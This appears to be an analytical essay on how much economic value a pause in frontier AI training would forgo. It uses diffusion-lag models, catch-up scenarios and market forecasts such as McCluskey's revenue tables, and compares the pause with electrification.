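Investors reacted quickly to the suggestion of a slowdown. *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell by 3 per cent, AMD's by 4 and Intel's by 6 on 14 September 2026, the Monday after Amodei published his first essay. SoftBank, a shareholder in OpenAI, lost 11 per cent. Amodei had asked for slower progress, not a halt, so a pause of several years might well cause a larger fall.

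A fall in share prices could affect adopters in several ways. Start-ups that adapt AI for law firms or hospitals often depend on investors' money. Any developer that sells inference below cost would have to raise its prices. Ordinary companies might also cut their budgets if the fall caused a wider downturn. Integrating AI is easy to postpone because the costs come first and the benefits are uncertain.

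Joel Brookhart, who covers AI companies at the research firm SemiAnalysis, nevertheless told the Los Angeles Times that there would be no "material slowdown" in growth. Developers could keep serving customers with current models, and a pause would relieve them of a very large expense. Suppose a developer earns 100 but spends 50 on serving customers and 70 on training and research, for a loss of 20. If it could stop spending on training and research entirely, it would make a profit of 50. Its shares might still fall, because investors had been paying for the models it would build later. A fall in AI shares therefore needn't mean that developers lack the money to support adoption. Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 passed $11.5 billion, and it reportedly made its second consecutive quarterly profit.

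Developers would also have more reason to spend money on adoption. Thompson thinks Amodei's concern about safety is sincere, but that slowing down would also help the leading laboratories commercially, because their businesses have not kept up with the improvement in their models. A company with no new model to launch would have to grow through the models it already sells. It could hire more engineers to work in customers' offices, as Anthropic is doing through its joint venture Ode.

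In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) answers the broader fear that a slowdown would sink the economy. The resources now going into AI would not otherwise sit idle. Electricians who wire data centres, for instance, could wire factories or apartment blocks. People often overlook this when they subtract data-centre construction from recent GDP growth and conclude that growth would be far lower without it. Yglesias calls this "partial equilibrium thinking", because it changes one thing and holds the rest of the economy fixed.

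I find this convincing as a point about GDP over a few years, though workers and capital take time to move, and a sharp fall in share prices could do damage first. It gives less support to premise 3. An electrician who moves from building data centres to building apartments still adds to output but doesn't help an insurer use AI. The freed resources that would help adopters most are chips, which have few other uses, and engineers, who could do many kinds of work. If investors and engineers left AI during a pause, as AI Impacts thinks they tend to do when a government bans a technology, adopters would have plenty of computing power but too few people to help them use it.

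## How much value a pause would forgo, and when

Premise 4 concerns AI models that nobody would have trained, so no survey can test it directly, but a simple economic model can at least show which facts the premise depends on. Charlie_Guthmann asked how much value a pause would forgo over one year, five years, and longer periods, and the answers can differ greatly.

Two models that differ in one assumption lead to opposite conclusions about whether slow adoption of existing AI reduces the value a pause would forgo in the near term. In one, new AI starts to spread as soon as developers release it, no matter how much existing AI is still unused. In the other, new AI spreads only after older AI has been adopted. Both models use illustrative figures rather than estimates.

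### When each model spreads at its own pace

Let K be potential yearly value, meaning what the models available at a given time would create in a year if users fully absorbed them. Let V be the yearly value that users actually realize. Some users are close to the frontier and others are many years behind it, and h describes how those lags are spread. Then

V(t) = ∫ h(s) K(t − s) ds

The formula calculates today's realized value as an average of the potential in past years, with each year weighted by the share of users still at that year's level. If the lags are exponentially distributed with a mean of five years, users have absorbed 18 per cent of a new improvement after one year, 33 per cent after two, 63 per cent after five and 86 per cent after ten.

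The forgone value is V without a pause minus V with one. Everything that existed before the pause appears in both, and users absorb it on the same schedule in both, so it cancels out. If M is the potential missing because of the pause, what remains is

Loss(t) = ∫ h(s) M(t − s) ds

The loss is therefore the same whether the backlog is 50 or 5,000. Premise 1, which supporters of the argument defend at most length, matters only as evidence about lags. If potential value has long risen by 100 a year and users are on average five years behind, the backlog will be 500, so a large backlog is a sign that users are slow. The backlog cancels out only if premise 3 also holds. It does not cancel out if, for example, the pause changes the behaviour of firms that were waiting for a better model.

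Now suppose K rises by 100 a year, stops rising for two years, and then resumes at the old rate without making up the lost growth. The table shows how much the pause reduces yearly value at various times after it begins.

| Average lag | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Loss summed over the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 year | 37 | 114 | 196 | 200 | 86 |
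| 5 years | 9 | 35 | 110 | 167 | 24 |
| 10 years | 5 | 19 | 66 | 119 | 13 |

With an average lag of five years, premise 4 looks right during the pause. The total loss over those two years is 24, about an eighth of what it would be if users adopted everything immediately. But slow adoption only postpones most of the loss. After the pause, the yearly loss keeps growing towards 200, as it does with any average lag. The total over the first ten years is about 970, of which only a fortieth falls within the pause.

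Starting from a backlog of 500, realized value would have grown by 100 a year without the pause. With the pause, it grows by 91 in the first year and 74 in the second, nearly all of it from AI that already existed. Growth is slowest in the third year, at 70, even though training has resumed by then. A government that judged the pause on its last day would therefore conclude that it had forgone little value.

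Anyone who wanted to extend the pause could use the same reasoning. In this model, each further year of pause always forgoes about 9 in value by the end of that year, whether it is the first or the sixth, and 100 a year in the long run. If each extension is judged by the value forgone in its first year, a series of extensions that each seem to forgo little can add up to a very large loss.

Suppose 100 units equal 0.6 per cent of American output, or about $180 billion a year. At that pace, steady five-year lags would produce a backlog of about 3 per cent of output. The yearly loss would be about $17 billion after one year of the pause, $63 billion after two, and eventually $360 billion. If new models add potential value twice as fast, all three losses double.

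Potential value might also accelerate, which would change the long-run loss more than the short-run loss. After a pause with no catch-up, the economy follows its old path two years late, so the eventual loss is the value of two years of progress at that time. This is always 200 if potential value grows linearly, but half of everything AI would have provided if potential value doubles every two years. In the doubling case with five-year lags, realized value would be 21 per cent lower at the end of the pause, and the loss would approach 50 per cent only in later years.

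### Catching up afterwards

What developers do when the pause ends determines whether the long-run loss is permanent. In the next table, the average lag is still five years, and only AI progress after the second year changes.

| Progress after the pause | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Loss summed over all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to trend at once | 35 | 19 | 7 | 200 |
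| Returns to trend over two years | 35 | 44 | 16 | 400 |
| Continues at the old rate | 35 | 110 | 167 | No limit |
| Continues at half the old rate | 35 | 147 | 367 | No limit |

Even with an immediate return to trend, the total loss is 200, whether or not users lag. Every user still misses two years of improvements, but slower users miss them later. Slow diffusion therefore reduces the total in this case only if we give less weight to later losses.

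Returning to trend over two years means doing four years' work in two. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to think developers could do part of this. The paper models a laboratory whose computing power doubles every six months whether or not it is training, and in which four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast. In its scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually every cognitive task. After a 12-month pause at the start, the laboratory would have four times as much computing power as before. If it again put half of that into capability research, the paper's equations imply that it would finish in month 23, about five months late instead of twelve.

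Gan prefers a different restart, in which the laboratory uses only an eighth of its computing power to repeat its old path and spends much of what this frees on safety research. Every milestone would then arrive exactly a year late. So even if a laboratory could catch up, governments might forbid it for the same reasons they ordered the pause.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the length of task that AI agents can complete as depending on the computing power used in training and the quality of the algorithms. After a pause, a developer would have to recover lost progress in both. Training runs could return to their trend quickly if chips had piled up in the meantime. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also take computing power, so they would be behind if the pause had stopped the experiments too. A rule that stopped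 only the largest runs would leave less to recover.

The same model shows why the last row of the table is possible. When computing power for research and development grows half as fast, so does the length of task that agents can complete. Using OpenAI's spending projections, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that agents would succeed at half of month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if computing power kept to its trend. An investment slump after a pause could similarly delay progress by much longer than the pause itself. The model assumes that computing power limits progress and that automated researchers cannot get around this limit. If they can, slower investment would matter less, and a laboratory might catch up faster.

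History gives little reason to expect a quick return to trend, though AI Impacts found few cases that resemble a pause. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then rose rapidly to its old trend, but it stalled for a technical reason, that the next generation of cables needed three changes to work together, so it is weak evidence about a halt imposed from outside. The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments that scientists adopted in 1974 is a closer precedent. It ended after a conference the following year, but strict guidelines replaced it, and the rules are still tighter than before the moratorium. In nuclear power, advocates of looser regulation hope it would bring construction costs back to those of the 1960s, not to the far lower level they would have reached by now if the 1960s trend had continued.

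Some proposals would deliberately make it difficult to catch up after a pause. According to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, one aim of the hardwired pause is to keep old training chips from being used in a renewed race. Even after a country ended the pause, no one could train a frontier model at scale until factories started making such chips again. This might be the right choice for safety, but it would also put the economy close to the third or fourth row of the table.

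### New AI at the back of a queue

In the first model, organizations absorb more AI whenever more is available. With exponential five-year lags, they absorb a fifth of the backlog each year, so they absorb 100 when the backlog is 500 and 80 when it is 400. But an organization's capacity to change may not depend on how much AI it has yet to adopt. A hospital with only two people who can connect software to its patient records will not complete more projects just because a developer has released another AI model.

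In the second model, organizations can absorb only 50 a year and already have a queue of 500. Without a pause, new AI models add 100 a year, and after two years the queue has grown to 600. With a pause, it shrinks to 400. Realized value is the same either way because organizations still absorb 50 a year. The existing queue would last ten years even if nobody trained another AI model, so a two-year pause forgoes no value for at least ten years. If new AI models kept adding more than organizations could absorb after the pause, the queue would never run out and the pause would never reduce realized value.

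Supporters of this argument must show that better AI would not increase the amount organizations absorb in a year, which is a stronger claim than that a backlog exists. The evidence conflicts. The share of working hours in which Americans use AI grew slowly over two years in which models improved greatly, which suggests that organizations' capacity to absorb AI is fixed. But Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly 40 per cent a month after agents improved, which suggests that at least some customers had been limited by the AI available to them.

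A new model might also take less work to absorb. If the next generation took a third less staff time for the same value, organizations could use it for projects already in the queue and absorb 75 a year instead of 50. A two-year pause would postpone that increase, leaving yearly value 25 lower after one year and 50 lower after two. The gap would remain until the queue ran out. A long queue would not prevent this loss, because the loss comes from moving through the queue more slowly.

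Capable agents could also do some of the integration work, adding to the capacity that the model treats as fixed. This would help most with technical obstacles and least with legal ones.

The queue model also assumes that organizations take on projects in order of arrival, but sensible managers would start with the most valuable. If they can complete ten projects a year, each adding 5 to yearly value, and new models make possible five projects a year that add 8 each, managers would do those five first and gain 65 a year instead of 50. A two-year pause would then leave yearly value 30 lower by its end, even with hundreds of units of worthwhile projects still waiting. The size of this loss depends on what is left in the queue. If firms have already done the best projects that existing AI allows, projects that need new models will easily outrank the rest.

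A pause would also free the capacity that firms now spend moving existing systems to newer models. If that work takes a sixth of their staff's time, firms could absorb 60 a year during a pause instead of 50, and after two years realized value would be 20 higher than without a pause. This gain would have to be weighed against the losses described in the other objections, and nobody has measured any of the four.

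Treating the economy as having a single queue of AI projects is misleading, because one firm can't use another's queue. If a hospital has ten years of projects waiting and a software company has none, the software company loses from the first day of the pause, even though the hospital's queue is long.

### Coding, research and AI development

Adoption lags are shortest in work where people can use a better model without changing much else. Programmers are the clearest example. Some switch to better models within weeks, so a pause would affect them almost at once.

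Research can be even faster. In Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, Rajan contrasts his bank's slow progress with mathematics, where OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts that claim to solve 377 open questions. Its model could produce them without any customer first redesigning a department. Mathematicians have to check the proofs, but that is a far smaller task than reorganizing a bank.

Discoveries can still take a long time to produce benefits. A new drug has to go through trials, so a two-year pause that delayed its discovery might not affect patients for several years, but they would then wait two years longer for the drug. Catching up later would help only the patients who were still alive. A yearly total that returns to trend therefore understates this kind of loss.

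AI development itself probably has the shortest lag, because the people who build a new model are also the first to use it. IFP, a think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says it is less clear how much this would speed up AI. In Gan's scenario, the strongest model makes research ten times as fast as the first one did with the same computing power. If anything like that is true, potential value would rise faster over time, not by a steady 100 a year. A halt would also interrupt the process that speeds up later progress, so the eventual loss could be much larger than two years of progress at today's pace. However, many supporters of a pause most want to stop this use of AI, and they would count much of the lost speed as a benefit.

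A small group of fast users can change the near-term loss a good deal, even if the average lag stays the same. For example, if a fifth of the value from new models reaches users at once and the rest takes an average of 6¼ years, the average lag is still five years.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Loss summed over the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users share one spread of lags | 9 | 35 | 110 | 167 | 24 |
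| A fifth of the value has no lag | 26 | 63 | 115 | 162 | 56 |

The loss during the pause more than doubles, from 24 to 56, while the loss after ten years hardly changes. Surveys of typical firms would miss most of the difference. The near-term loss depends more on how much of the value goes to the fastest users than on how far behind the average firm is.

These users might still gain at first if the pause gave them more computing power. Under the AI Futures Project's stopgap rule, which would reserve all computing power for inference, customers' share in Gan's model would rise from 45 to 100 per cent. The value they receive grows with the square root of computing power times the quality of the model. The equations imply that customers would start a 12-month pause with 49 per cent more value than they would have without it. They would still be about 6 per cent ahead at the end, because quality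 improves slowly in the scenario's first year. By month 18 they would receive 59 per cent less than without the pause, and they would draw level again only when the laboratory caught up around month 23. The loss comes mostly after the pause even though the model assumes that customers benefit from each improvement immediately.

Gan estimates that customers would give up about 4 to 13 per cent of five years of service value under a policy that first moves all computing power to safety research, including the computing power that had served them. These estimates are not for a frontier training pause, which would leave existing models in use.

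Some customers say they would feel the loss quickly. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that the deal will slow improvements to paid subscriptions. Subscribers can benefit from a new model without reorganizing a department, so the complaint is plausible for people who use the newest models heavily. The article also quotes David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, who says its model is about six months behind the leaders and fears that a freeze would preserve the gap. But a pause that stopped only the training of models more capable than the best existing ones would let the institute keep training until it caught up, so its customers would keep getting better models for at least part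 of the pause.

### McCluskey's pause of 2028

Peter McCluskey, an investor, built a fuller model in *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) because he was worried about his own shares and wanted to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause. In his scenario, an international agency drastically limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90 per cent, and capabilities improve at a fifth of the unrestricted rate. From 2030, regulators allow progress at half the unrestricted rate.

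The model's "training dependence" input is the share of AI's near-term economic value that requires new frontier training runs, which is close to premise 4 expressed as a number. McCluskey sets it at 0.5, with a low value of 0.25 and a high value of 0.8. He chose these values by judgement, so the model's results follow from a view about premise 4 and don't test the premise.

The table shows his central forecast of yearly revenue in the fast-growing part of the AI sector.

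| Year | Without a pause | With a pause | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $930 billion | $930 billion | None |
| 2028 | $1.52 trillion | $911 billion | $604 billion |
| 2029 | $2.43 trillion | $1.22 trillion | $1.22 trillion |
| 2030 | $3.84 trillion | $1.67 trillion | $2.17 trillion |
| 2035 | $32.4 trillion | $7.4 trillion | $25.0 trillion |
| 2040 | $200.6 trillion | $26.0 trillion | $174.6 trillion |

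McCluskey's 40 per cent loss in the first year is a loss of AI-sector revenue, which includes what companies spend on training. Forgone value is what users would have got from AI, so his figure need not contradict the idea that slow diffusion delays the loss of value to users. His starting figure for 2025 is $350 billion. According to *After the AI Crash* (2026), OpenAI earned $13 billion that year and Anthropic $4 billion, together about a twentieth of that figure. Most of the rest must have come from other businesses, and the sectors in his model include chipmakers and large cloud companies.

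If training spending made up a hypothetical 40 per cent of the sector's revenue, cutting it by 90 per cent would reduce revenue by 36 per cent, nearly the whole first-year loss, even if every user kept getting the same benefits. When a developer stops buying chips, the chipmaker loses revenue but the developer saves that money, and the labour and materials that would have gone into the chips can eventually be used elsewhere.

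The widening gap after 2030 has more to do with forgone value, but only part of it comes from the pause. If the pause only delayed revenue by two years, the 2040 figure would be $101 trillion, McCluskey's no-pause forecast for 2038. He instead forecasts $26 trillion, which is about five and a half years behind the no-pause forecast. So about $100 trillion of the 2040 gap corresponds to a two-year delay, and the other $75 trillion to the additional slowdown, most of which comes from regulation after the pause.

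The size of these numbers depends on an assumption that economic growth would rise to 30 per cent a year by 2040, which McCluskey presents more as what markets would expect in 2028 than as his own forecast. AI revenue in 2040 would be more than six times America's current output. The model also implies that AI companies would lose about $840 trillion in market value, though it values them at only $37 trillion just before the pause. The later figures are best read as showing how a lower growth rate compounds.

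His forecast for share prices changes surprisingly little with the length of the pause. The S&P 500 falls by 27.5 per cent for a one-year pause, 27.8 per cent for two years and 29.6 per cent for four. The fall depends more on training dependence, rising from 22.2 per cent at its low value to 31.2 per cent at its high value. It evidently reflects much more than the value lost while training is stopped, including a brief panic among investors and their expectations for the years after. Shares in companies outside AI fall by 12 per cent at first but are only 0.6 per cent down after a year. This is a little closer to what premise 4 predicts for firms that use AI, although lower interest rates during the pause also support their shares.

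A fall in share prices would come early because it reflects losses that investors expect years later, so adding it to those later losses would count the same losses twice. Much of the public argument is about markets. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* cites estimates that AI-related spending accounts for about half of American GDP growth, and reports that the S&P 500 has gained nearly $33 trillion in value since ChatGPT appeared. A pause could cause unemployment or a financial crisis, and that hardship would be a real near-term cost. But data-centre construction and share prices measure what people invest in AI and hope for from it, not how much users would miss by 2030 if they still had only the models of 2028.

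### Pausing electricity in 1880

Some opponents of a pause compare it to pausing electricity in 1880. They argue that halting electricity would have threatened progress in most other technologies. In simple growth models, AI able to replace human labour would make the economy grow at least ten times as fast. If so, AI would eventually account for nearly all innovation and improvement in living standards, and stopping it would be much like stopping technology altogether.

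The comparison is better evidence of the size of the loss than of its timing. American factories took about forty years to make full use of electric power, so a halt from 1880 to 1882 would have lost them almost nothing by 1882. If nobody had made up the lost time, the large productivity gains of the 1920s would have come two years later. Output per hour in manufacturing rose by about 5½ per cent a year in that decade. If electrification caused between a quarter and a half of the rise, as later studies estimate, factory workers in the mid-1920s would have produced roughly 3 to 5 per cent less per hour, about forty years after the pause. As in the first model, the loss is negligible at first and substantial decades later.

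The comparison with electrification understates the case for a pause in one respect, because there was hardly any electrical equipment for factories to adopt in 1880, whereas existing AI could take many organizations years to absorb. If AI will provide nearly all growth, abandoning it permanently would be enormously expensive, but the cost of a two-year pause depends on when that growth would have started and whether developers catch up afterward.

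The value a pause would forgo also depends on whether other technologies need better AI or only wider use of existing AI. McCluskey is moderately confident that AI already has nearly enough general intelligence for robots to transform the economy, so he assumes that a pause would hardly slow robots. If he is right, economic growth could speed up even while frontier training was paused. But robot developers also need chips for training and simulated practice, so a rule that restricted the chip supply would slow them too.

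The case against a pause is strongest for AI that can do whole jobs by itself. Adopting it would require far less reorganization, so long lags might no longer delay the loss from a pause. RAND compares an "Agent World", in which autonomous AI can completely replace human workers, with a "Tool World", in which AI only assists them. If Agent World raised annual growth from 2 to 20 per cent, a two-year pause just before it would leave output 28 per cent below the path without a pause, and the gap would remain unless developers caught up. If such AI is still ten years away, the same pause today would cause little of this loss until the ten years had passed.

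RAND treats its results as an upper bound because Agent World assumes that developers have made advanced AI safe and deployed it successfully, which nobody has yet done. Supporters of a pause dispute that assumption more than the calculations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people have to avoid the risks if they want to benefit from the growth. If he is right about the risks, a pause forgoes the 28 per cent only if the AI would have been safe without the pause.
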